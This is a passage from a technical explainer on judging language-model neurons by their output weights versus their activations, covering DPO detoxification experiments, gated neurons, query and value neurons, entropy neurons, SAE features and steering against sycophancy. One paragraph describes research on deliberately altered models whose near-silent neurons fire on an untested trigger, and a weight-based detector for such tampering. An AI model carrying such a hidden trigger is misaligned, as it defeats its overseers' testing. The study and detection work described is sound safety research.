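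$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 20 million tokens, the bound is about one token in 7 million. Yang and colleagues averaged activations over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 prompts, or about 24,000 tokens in total. A neuron that stayed inactive on all of them would only have a bound of one in 8,000. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the true bounds are looser. They also apply only to text similar to the test set.

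### Neurons that are always on

Some of the neurons that Voita and colleagues found behave much like neuron C in the worked example, which fires equally with and without the behaviour. They fire at certain positions in the text, whatever the text is about. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons together cover every position. A positional neuron will have the same average activation on toxic and harmless texts if they have the same length, but if the lengths differ, it will show a contrast unrelated to toxicity.

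A constant contribution can still matter, because it works like a bias. Suppose, crudely, that a model writes an insult whenever the residual stream's component along the toxicity direction exceeds 5. Neuron C adds 1.05 to that component on every text. Removing neuron C would prevent the insult where the component is between 5 and 6.05, and would change nothing elsewhere.

### Why small negative activations are common

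The two smooth activation functions in common use are SiLU, which is the gate function $\phi$ in SwiGLU, and GELU:

$$\operatorname{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Both functions multiply their input by a number between 0 and 1, so a negative input always gives a negative output.

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
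| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.000 | 3.928 |

ReLU is flat below zero, so a neuron that is off for every training example gets no gradient and cannot recover. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU still have some slope there, so the neuron can recover. With these functions, however, a neuron that is "off" usually still writes a little, in the direction opposite to its output weights.

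Most of GPT-2's neurons are off at most tokens, so many of its activations are slightly negative, including those of the neurons with the highest weight scores. Using prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, Yang and colleagues plotted the average activations of the 100 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that aligned best with their toxicity probe. Most of the averages were slightly negative, which means that most of these neurons, on average, pushed the residual stream very slightly away from toxicity.

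However, an average can hide rare but strong firing. A neuron with an activation of −0.05 at 98 tokens out of 100 and 2 at the other two has an average of −0.009. If those two tokens each come just before a swear word, the neuron may matter a great deal. The plot shows that these neurons are quiet most of the time, but it doesn't rule out that they fire strongly when the model is about to swear.

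### Closed gates and reversed signs

In a gated model, a closed gate shrinks the neuron's linear reading and reverses its sign. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) counts a gate as closed when the gate's reading is zero or negative. In the ten gated models it examined, 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. SiLU never goes below −0.278, so a closed gate passes on at most 28% of the linear reading.

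Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B for which the small values seem to matter. Its output weights point away from forms of the word "again", so one would expect it to suppress "again". But when "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", the gate reading is slightly negative and the linear reading is positive. The activation is therefore negative, and the neuron promotes "again". Another of their neurons promotes "when" through large negative activations. They chose these neurons because they were easy to interpret, and all of them are in the last few layers, so the examples don't show how often such reversals happen.

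At large activations, a gated neuron has two separate triggers. When the gate reading $g$ is large, $\phi(g)$ is close to $g$, and the activation is approximately the product of the gate reading and the linear reading $u$. We can rewrite this as

$$m\approx g\,u=\tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\right]$$

The activation is strongly positive when the stream points along the sum of the neuron's two input vectors and strongly negative when it points along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each gated neuron as two features with opposite outputs. The paper reports that the two input directions are roughly perpendicular, so the features' triggers should usually have little in common. If a neuron's output weights have a cosine of 0.3 with toxicity, one trigger makes it push towards toxicity and the other makes it push away.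 The output weights don't show which trigger is more common in toxic text.

Each closed gate passes very little, but their outputs can add up. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.02 and a dot product of 0.05 with the behaviour direction. Together they move the stream by −1.0, as much as a single neuron with an activation of 5 and a dot product of −0.2. If the signs were random, the total would typically be only about 0.03, so the small activations matter only if something makes their signs agree.

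Dam and Gopalakrishnan found one such source of agreement. Many neurons have output weights that point partly along their linear input weights, so they amplify that input direction when the gate is open and subtract a little of it when the gate is closed. On average, a gated MLP layer's output opposed a direction in its input by 15% to 46% of that direction's size. Closed-gate neurons of this type accounted for at least 59% of the effect in every gated model. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The outputs of neighbouring layers tended to cancel at first, with an average cosine of −0.184. The cosine rose to +0.021 by the end of training, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the function unchanged.

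These results are about directions in general, not toxicity specifically. But they suggest that a neuron that both reads and writes along a toxicity direction will slightly reduce toxicity whenever its gate is closed, which may be most of the time.

### Toxic neurons and DPO

Much of the evidence on aligned but inactive neurons comes from a disagreement about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to give the preferred one. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They built a training set of 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

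Lee and colleagues found their toxic neurons with a weight score, taking the 128 neurons whose output weights had the highest cosine similarity with a toxicity probe. DPO hardly changed these weights, and every weight vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. However, the toxic neurons' activations fell, and the trained model is less than half as toxic as the original. A weight score would miss nearly all of this change, because ranking the neurons against the same probe before and after training would give almost the same list.

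According to Lee and colleagues, DPO adds an offset to the residual stream, which moves it out of the regions where the toxic neurons fire. Many small changes in earlier layers combine to produce the offset. Most of the changes to output weights in those layers pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They attribute this to GELU, which gave most of the earlier neurons small negative activations that reversed the effect of the weight changes. So even in this account, neurons that a researcher might dismiss as inactive produced much of the offset.

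Yang and colleagues tested whether DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. They took the 256 neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe in each of four pre-DPO models and set their activations to the averages measured after DPO (activation patching). If the explanation is right, patching these neurons should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | 256 best-aligned neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
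|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

(Yang and colleagues also give Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its share to 18%.)

The 256 best-aligned neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect, but they make up just 0.06% of the neurons in Llama and Mistral and 0.26% in GPT-2 Medium. If all neurons contributed equally to the reduction, these 256 would account for a much smaller share than they did. Neurons with high cosines therefore seem to have a larger effect than average.

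The words a neuron promotes were not a reliable guide to its effect either. Yang and colleagues also patched only the neurons with a toxic word among the ten tokens closest to their output weights. GPT-2 Medium had 59 such neurons, which accounted for 19.7% of DPO's reduction, most of what the full 256 achieved. Mistral had 14, which accounted for only 0.6%. Nearly all the effect of Mistral's best-aligned neurons therefore came from neurons with no obvious link to toxic words.

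### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's output along the toxicity probe changed after DPO. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. The researchers divided the neurons that moved away into four groups, by the direction of their output weights and the sign of their activation before DPO. The table gives each group's share.

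| Output weights | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

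A search for strongly firing neurons with toxic output weights would find only neurons in the top row. The bottom row is just as relevant, because a neuron with "anti-toxic" output weights and a negative activation pushes the residual stream towards toxicity, and pushes less as its activation rises towards zero.

Chance would produce the near-equal shares in Llama, so they need not reflect careful balance. About half of Llama's neurons have negative activations, and about half of any large set of random vectors point away from a given direction. If the two properties are independent, each group should contain about a quarter of the neurons.

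The contributions were not exactly equal. Neurons in the top and bottom rows, which pushed towards toxicity before DPO, make up 50.9% of the total in Llama, 57.4% in Gemma, 57.8% in GPT-2 Medium and 59.5% in Mistral. DPO also tended to move activations towards zero, whatever the direction of the output weights. The correlation between a neuron's original activation and the size of its drop puts the models in the same order, at 0.03 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma, 0.26 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.35 in Mistral. This is consistent with some neurons pushing less towards toxicity simply because they became less active in general. Yang and colleagues think the correlation is probably an artefact of regression to the mean.

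The change in a neuron's activation after DPO did not correlate with the neuron's cosine with the probe, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.004 in all four models. DPO therefore did not preferentially change the activations of the neurons with the highest weight scores.

Patching all four groups at once reduced toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. These reductions were 121%, 85%, 94% and 117% as large as DPO's. The selection guarantees part of this result, so the figures are weaker evidence of a complete explanation than they seem. A neuron could join a group only if its output had moved away from toxicity, which excluded all the neurons that had moved the other way. It is unsurprising that patching the remaining neurons could reduce toxicity more than DPO did. The finding that activations fell in toxic-aligned neurons and rose in anti-toxic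 ones also follows almost directly from the definition of the groups, since the output weights hardly changed.

Patching the neurons that Yang and colleagues had left out was a better test of the method. It raised toxicity in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama. The sign of the change in a neuron's contribution, which depends on both its weights and its activation, therefore predicted which half of the neurons would raise toxicity and which would lower it.

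The percentages for different sets aren't additive, however. In Llama, patching the roughly 61,000 neurons in the top row lowered toxicity to 0.488, the same score as patching the 256 best-aligned neurons. In Mistral, patching about 71,000 neurons in that row had less effect than patching the 256. Later layers respond to the combined change, so the effect of a set depends on what else has changed. The 3.1% for Llama is the effect of patching those neurons alone, not a fixed share of the total.

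### What DPO changed and what makes a model toxic

Yang and colleagues' experiment shows convincingly that DPO doesn't work mainly by reducing the activations of the neurons with the highest weight scores. It is weaker evidence about what made the model toxic before DPO. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on toxic prompts before DPO and 2.9 afterwards. Patching in the post-DPO activation will change almost nothing, even if the neuron was one of the main sources of toxicity. DPO may have compensated for that neuron elsewhere in the model because that was easier.

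We would have to remove the best-aligned neurons from the untrained model to measure how much they contribute to the original behaviour. Subtracting their output weights from the residual stream doesn't measure this, because the subtraction has the same effect whether or not the neurons fire. When Lee and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of the most toxic-aligned output vector from the final layer of GPT-2 Medium, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305. This shows that the direction affects toxicity, but it is no evidence that the neuron was responsible.

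The small negative averages in GPT-2 Medium are more direct evidence that most of the top-ranked neurons do little, but they have the rare-firing problem described above. Patching has a related problem. Yang and colleagues replaced each activation with a constant, so a neuron could no longer fire briefly at important moments. Some of the drop in toxicity may come from this loss of variation rather than from the new level that DPO gave the neuron.

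### Small edits to half the neurons

The same researchers also found a good use for the weight score. They reduced toxicity without training by making very small changes to the activations of a large share of the neurons. For each selected neuron, they moved the activation by 1% in whichever direction would reduce its output along the toxicity probe. A toxic-aligned neuron with a positive activation, for example, had its activation multiplied by 0.99, and one with a negative activation had it multiplied by 1.01. With an edit of relative size $\alpha$ to a set $S$ of neurons, the direct change along the unit probe direction $\hat w$ is

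$$-\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\left|m_i\,(v_i\cdot\hat w)\right|$$

Every term has the same sign, so none of them cancel. In Llama, 55% of the neurons is about 252,000 neurons. If their terms are similar in size, their sum is about 500 times as large as it would typically be with random signs.

Selecting the 55% of neurons with the highest cosines gave toxicity scores of 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. This matched or beat DPO in every model, but it damaged the models' ability to continue Wikipedia text more than DPO did. In Llama, the F1 score for word overlap with the real continuation fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

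The choice of neurons mattered less than one might expect. When Yang and colleagues instead selected the 55% of neurons with the smallest activations, toxicity fell to 0.111 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.258 in Llama, 0.330 in Gemma and 0.229 in Mistral. These results were better than those from the cosine ranking in one model and worse in three. Both versions of the edit used the output weights to decide which way to change each activation. So a weight score can give the right sign for changing a very large number of neurons without identifying a few decisive ones.

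These results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on the formula. The quietest neurons have the smallest activations, so changing them by 1% should have very little direct effect, yet toxicity fell by nearly half in Llama. Changing activations by 5% instead of 1%, in the 50% of neurons with the highest cosines, should have had a larger effect than the original edit, but it had a smaller one in all four models. Indirect effects through later layers may explain some of this, but it is not clear how.

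### Neurons that are toxic on one axis only

The sign of a weight score can be ambiguous if the behaviour has several parts. Yang and colleagues found three toxicity axes in GPT-2 Medium, and 74.7% of neurons pointed towards toxicity on at least one axis and away from it on another.

This figure is almost exactly what chance would produce. If the three signs were independent coin tosses, all three would agree a quarter of the time, so 75% of neurons would have mixed signs. Most neurons probably have almost no alignment with any of the axes, so their signs mean very little. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium contains many neurons that promote one kind of toxicity while suppressing another.

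After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had moved towards toxicity on one axis and away from it on another. This follows from how their output weights align with the axes, since DPO left those weights nearly fixed. A neuron has only one activation, so when it changes, the neuron's output changes on all three axes in proportion to its alignment with each. A neuron aligned positively with one axis and negatively with another must therefore move towards toxicity on one and away from it on the other.

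For a neuron that does align strongly with more than one axis, the ambiguity is real. Take a neuron with a cosine of 0.25 with the axis for curses and −0.20 with the axis for sexual terms. If it fires, it promotes the first and suppresses the second. Against a single toxicity direction halfway between the two axes, its cosine would be only 0.04:

$$\frac{0.25-0.20}{\sqrt2}\approx0.04$$

If the probe gave more weight to curses, the neuron could rank near the top and still reduce toxicity on text where the main risk is sexual content. A researcher who cares about both kinds of toxicity should score the neuron on each separately.

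### Inputs nobody has tried

The best reason to take a high weight score seriously when the neuron does nothing in tests is that the tests may not contain its trigger. Voita and colleagues leave open whether the silent neurons in OPT can never fire or whether they fire only on patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. At the upper limit of one token in 7 million, such a neuron could still fire about 140 times a day in a model that processes a billion tokens daily.

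The DPO experiments give some support to this argument. After training, the toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium were less active, and an activation contrast measured on the new model would probably have ranked them lower. But Lee and colleagues restored toxicity to its original level by making a few of the best-aligned neurons easier to trigger. The weight score had correctly identified neurons that could still produce the behaviour but no longer did so on the test prompts. GPT-2 Medium is a small model without gates, and the same intervention may not work as well in Llama, where the best-aligned neurons had very little effect when patched.

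Deliberately altered models provide a more extreme example. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons which stay near zero on ordinary inputs can fire on a trigger that nobody has tested, and a detector that used only the weights flagged 91.4% of altered models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. The detector looks for signs of tampering rather than alignment with a behaviour direction, so it is not a weight score in the usual sense. Its false-positive rate is also high for routine screening. If one model in a hundred were altered, fewer than one in ten flagged models would actually be altered.

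In an ordinary model, the difficulty is that many silent neurons will align with a behaviour by chance. To decide which of them deserve attention, a researcher can look at their input weights as well, to see what would make them fire. Sometimes this can even show that a neuron is permanently dead. In a ReLU model with biases, such as OPT, a neuron fires only if $k\cdot x+\beta>0$, where $\beta$ is its bias. The normalised stream $x$ has length $\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions, once we fold the scaling and offset of the normalisation into $k$ and $\beta$. So if

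$$\beta<-\sqrt n\,\lVert k\rVert$$

no input can make the neuron fire, and its weight score is irrelevant. Llama's MLP layers have no biases, so there is always some direction of the stream that would open a neuron's gate. The weights reveal what that direction is, but not whether any text would ever move the stream that way.

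## Neurons that matter without aligned weights

A neuron whose output weights are perpendicular to the behaviour direction has a weight score of zero, but the behaviour may still depend on it. The score measures only the neuron's direct effect, which is what it adds along that direction. The neuron's output can also change what later layers compute, which is its indirect effect. This effect can run through later neurons, attention heads or the normalisation of the residual stream.

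### Switching on later neurons

Suppose neuron $i$ in layer 5 fires when the prompt contains an insult, but its output weights have nothing to do with toxicity. Neuron $j$ in layer 20 has input weights that point along neuron $i$'s output, so it fires too, and its own output weights point towards toxicity. In a plain MLP, neuron $i$ changes neuron $j$'s reading of the stream by $m_i(k_j\cdot v_i)$. If the change is small, neuron $j$'s activation changes by this amount times the slope of the activation function, $f'(z_j)$, where $z_j$ is neuron $j$'s reading. Adding up over all later neurons, and ignoring normalisation and longer paths, neuron $i$ moves the stream along the behaviour direction by

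$$m_i\sum_j (k_j\cdot v_i)\,f'(z_j)\,(v_j\cdot\hat b)$$

Neuron $i$'s own weight score, $v_i\cdot\hat b$, doesn't appear in this sum. If $m_i=3$ and there are 20 later neurons, each with $k_j\cdot v_i=0.5$, a slope of 1 and $v_j\cdot\hat b=0.2$, the total is 6.0, over five times the largest contribution in the worked example.

Neuron $i$ has a weight score and a contribution contrast of zero, so ranking by either would list the 20 later neurons but miss the one that activates them. The activation contrast would rank neuron $i$ highly, as it did neuron D. But if neuron $i$ fires equally on all text, like neuron C, its activation contrast is also zero, even though the later neurons may need its constant input to fire.

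The weights alone are enough to list the possible paths, since $k_j\cdot v_i$ and $v_j\cdot\hat b$ are both fixed. They don't determine the slope, which is close to zero for a later neuron that is firmly off. A neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B can also act through more than 370,000 later neurons, so some of the products will be large by chance.

Many neurons appear to detect one thing and write another. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's output weights with its gate weights and its linear input weights in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons had output weights with a cosine beyond ±0.5 with at least one of the two, and this share reached about half in layers 7 to 11. Gerstner and Schütze call the other 75% "orthogonal output" neurons. One such neuron in OLMo-7B responds when the residual stream suggests words like "here" or "therein", and promotes "there".

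The 75% probably overstates how many neurons write something unrelated to their input. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 dimensions, in which a random cosine has a standard deviation of 0.018. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 would count as orthogonal even though its output is closely related to its input. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many of the "orthogonal" ones pointed partly towards their linear input weights. So a neuron that detects toxicity will often write partly along the same direction, and the weight score may then find it. The exception is the last few layers, where outputs tend to oppose inputs.

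Perpendicular vectors can also represent similar concepts. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are perpendicular but both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. They think many gated neurons detect a single concept twice in this way, once through the gate and once through the linear input. Similarly, a neuron's output weights can have a cosine of zero with one toxicity direction and 0.71 with another that represents toxicity just as well.

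### Query neurons and value neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, gave names to the two ends of such a path. A value neuron directly raises the probability of the answer, and a query neuron helps to activate value neurons. They studied how GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B recall facts of six types, such as capitals, colours and months. To find value neurons for an answer $w$, they added each neuron's output to the stream $h$ at its layer and measured the increase in log probability:

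$$\log p(w\mid h+m_iv_i)-\log p(w\mid h)$$

To find query neurons, they took the dot product of a neuron's output with the input weights of the value neurons, which is the term $m_i(k_j\cdot v_i)$ in the formula above. They also applied both scores inside attention heads, treating each column of a head's output matrix as the output weights of an "attention neuron".

The value neurons were in the deeper layers of both models. Most of the activation of the MLP value neurons came from attention neurons in the middle and later layers, and MLP neurons in the early and middle layers activated those attention neurons. For a question about the capital of France, the path might start with MLP neurons that fire on "France" and write to the residual stream at that token. An attention head then copies what they wrote to the last token, where deep MLP neurons read it and promote "Paris".

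Setting 1,000 early query neurons to zero for each sentence lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, while setting 1,000 random neurons to zero lowered it by 1.1%. In GPT-2 Large, 1,000 neurons are about 0.5% of the MLP neurons, and in Llama-7B they are about 0.3%. Removing 300 value neurons lowered the probability by more than 99%.

The result shows that early neurons can be essential to an answer, but the random control is weak. Yu and Ananiadou used neurons' actual outputs to choose the query neurons for each sentence, so the chosen neurons were active, while most random neurons would have been nearly inactive. Removing 1,000 active neurons could also damage the model in general, so a fall in the probability of one word doesn't show that the model lost a fact. Random neurons with equally large outputs would be a better control.

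A weight score would miss most of these query neurons. When Yu and Ananiadou looked up which words each neuron's output weights promote, they found that most value neurons promoted words related to the answer. One value neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries. Only a few query neurons promoted related words. Far more neurons appeared only on the query list than on both lists.

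An activation contrast might do only a little better, because the query neurons that matter vary more from sentence to sentence than the value neurons do. A neuron that matters for only a few sentences will have a small average contrast over the whole dataset. The researchers counted the neurons of each kind that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences about one type of fact. As a share of 300, the count in GPT-2 Large was 27.6% for value neurons and 15.7% for query neurons. In Llama-7B, the figures were 14.1% and 5.2%.

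Even for direct effects, neither weights nor activations alone were enough. Yu and Ananiadou removed the top ten MLP neurons for each sentence according to several scores. In Llama-7B, the right answer's probability averaged 21.5% before removal. Removing the neurons whose output weights ranked the answer highest lowered this to 18.1%, while removing those with the largest activations raised it to 22.9%. Removing the top neurons by the product of these two scores lowered it to 13.0%, and using the log-probability score lowered it to 9.2%. The pattern in GPT-2 Large was the same.

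### Moving information through attention

When a neuron fires at one token, an attention head can carry its output to another. The head multiplies the stream at the earlier token by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, then adds the result at the later token, scaled by an attention weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Through this head, the neuron moves the later token's stream along the behaviour direction by

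$$\alpha\,m_i\,\hat b\cdot(W_OW_Vv_i)=\alpha\,m_i\,(v_i\cdot b'),\qquad b'=W_V^\top W_O^\top\hat b$$

The output weights therefore need to align with $b'$, which can be perpendicular to $b$. A researcher can compute $b'$ for any head and score neurons against it without running the model. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and so up to 1,024 such directions, and a neuron with random output weights would have a cosine of about 0.05 with the closest one. The score also leaves out $\alpha$, which depends on the text.

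Work on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model, shows how much of a neuron's effect can travel this way. The editing method ROME rewrites the output weights of one MLP layer. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) applied ROME to layer 5 of Llama-2-7B and layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, and also tested three other methods. They used Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score to find which parts of the edited model raised the new answer's probability. For all four methods, most of the increase came from attention in the middle and later layers. MLP layers added little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama.

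ROME changes only MLP weights, so the MLP edit must have caused the change in attention's output. Ranking components by their direct contribution would still have picked out attention heads and missed the edited layer. Cao and colleagues also warn that where a fact seems to originate is a poor guide to where an intervention will work. Their steering method, which acts on attention and the residual stream over a range of middle and later layers, gave the new answer for 99% of the edited facts on one benchmark in both models. Steering only the MLP layers brought limited gains.

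A neuron can also control whether an attention head moves any information. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when it has no useful information to move, it has to attend to something, and it often puts nearly all of its attention on the first token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) proposes that this effectively turns the head off, because the head's output from that token is a constant vector, often close to zero. The paper also gives examples of neurons that seem to turn heads off in this way. Such a neuron writes a vector that the head's query matrix $W_Q$ turns into a match for the first token's key, $k_{\text{first}}$, so the head attends more to the first token and less to the others.

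A neuron may prevent a toxic reply by slightly changing a head's attention scores, even if the neuron's own output has no component along the toxicity direction. For example, if a head divides its attention equally between the first token and an insult, raising the first token's score by 2 increases that token's share from 50% to 88% and leaves 12% for the insult.

The paper finds these neurons from weights alone, using the dot product

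$$\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\cdot\left(W_Q^\top k_{\text{first}}\right)$$

In this weight score, the direction represents switching this head off rather than a behaviour. Output weights can therefore reveal this kind of indirect effect, but only if the researcher already knows which head matters.

### Changing the scale of the residual stream

Because the model normalises the stream before each layer and before the unembedding, a neuron can also affect a behaviour by making the stream longer. Suppose the stream has length $L$ and a neuron adds a vector of length $h$ that is perpendicular both to the stream and to every direction the model reads. The normalised stream then shrinks in all the directions that matter by the factor

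$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+h^2}}$$

With $L=40$ and $h=30$, the factor is 0.8. If a polite word led an insult by 5 in the final token scores, it now leads by 4, and the odds favouring it over the insult fall from about 148 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A model that samples its words is therefore nearly three times as likely to choose the insult, relative to the polite word. The model's choice doesn't change if it always takes the most likely word. The effect also requires a large output, since $h=5$ would shrink the stream by less than 1%.

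In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified neurons in the last layer that change the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. They call these entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons have unusually long output weight vectors but hardly favour any token over another. The researchers found that about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the token scores, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

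To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two tests gave about the same result. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in Llama-2-7B, Gemma 2B and several smaller models.

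One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, makes the model's predictions less confident when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average during the copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions and prevents very large errors on confident wrong ones. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation during the copy close to its level on the original passage, so the neuron is at the end of a path that starts in attention.

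A weight score based on a word list would be close to zero for every entropy neuron. The activation contrast would depend on the dataset. If toxic texts repeat the same insult more often than harmless ones, neuron 2378 may show a large contrast. A difference of means taken after the last layer would then include the neuron's own output, so the neuron's cosine with that direction could be well above zero. This wouldn't happen with a direction from the middle of the model.

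Researchers found entropy neurons by examining weights, as they did with the neurons that switch heads off. Entropy neurons stood out by the length of their output weights and the share of those weights that lies in the nearly unused dimensions, neither of which depends on alignment with a behaviour.

Sometimes the weights are aligned, but one would infer the wrong sign from them. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-410M whose output weights suppress common words and promote rare ones. It brings the model's predictions closer to the general frequencies of words, although its weights would lead one to expect the opposite. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to predict common words more often than they occur, which the neuron corrects.

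### Features that respond and features that produce

Research on sparse autoencoders has found a similar split between detecting a concept and producing it. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream $x$ from a few active features:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+c_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}a+c_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of $a$ to zero, and $c_{\text{enc}}$ and $c_{\text{dec}}$ are constants. Like a neuron, each feature has an activation and a fixed output vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

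Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's output vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became. They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both.

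Weights and activations can both link a feature to a word that the feature doesn't make the model write. The output vector of one feature in layer 8 promotes forms of the word "primary", and the feature fires on the same word, with an input score of 0.82. But amplifying it moderately has no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school" over and over. The feature seems to represent the current word rather than the next one, so later layers continue as if "primary" had already been written. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

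Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times better, but that figure compares their results with those of an earlier benchmark. Their own rerun without the filter already scored higher than the benchmark results, at 0.293 for layer 20 and 0.387 for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The strictest filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, a smaller improvement of 1.9 and 1.2 times. The filter also removes concepts whose feature steers badly, which leaves an easier set.

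The output score comes from an intervention, so these results don't favour weights over activations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers some support for alignment. It found that picking the features with the highest activation statistics was not the best way to steer. Features close to a probe's direction tended to steer comparably well, and the paper suggests adding them to the selection.

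### Steering with vectors that are not aligned

Two vectors can change a behaviour by similar amounts while pointing in quite different directions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors that other researchers had made for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, reduce sycophancy. They compared these vectors with a standard sycophancy direction, a difference of means from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each test question stated a user's view on a philosophical issue and offered two answers, one of which agreed with the user. The table shows how much each vector changed the model's log odds of choosing the agreeing answer.

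| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy direction, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random vectors, added (average of ten) | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three role vectors had 68% of the standard direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, although their cosines with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, adding the role vectors reduced sycophancy even though their cosines were zero or slightly positive, which means they moved the stream, if anything, slightly towards sycophancy along the standard direction.

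The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length produced about 40% of the roles' average effect, and their effects varied widely, so part of the reduction may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The choice of roles also matters. Steering towards Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the tuning procedure selected steering away from them.

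This result shows that a low cosine with one behaviour direction doesn't rule out a large effect on the behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence about neurons. Kelkar and colleagues added a vector of length 2,000 in Gemma, and 200 in Qwen, at every token. A single neuron writes only at the tokens where it fires, and its activation limits how much it writes. They also didn't look for neurons that write along the role vectors, and the model may normally produce these directions with thousands of neurons or with attention. As the researchers point out, a low cosine also doesn't show that the vectors work through separate mechanisms. Later layers might turn both into the same change.

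A neuron with a cosine of 0.15 to a role vector is nearly perpendicular to it, but would still rank well above chance, because random cosines in models of this size have a standard deviation of about 0.015. A weight score would miss a neuron that wrote along a role vector only if its cosine were much closer to zero.

### Tracking a behaviour without causing it

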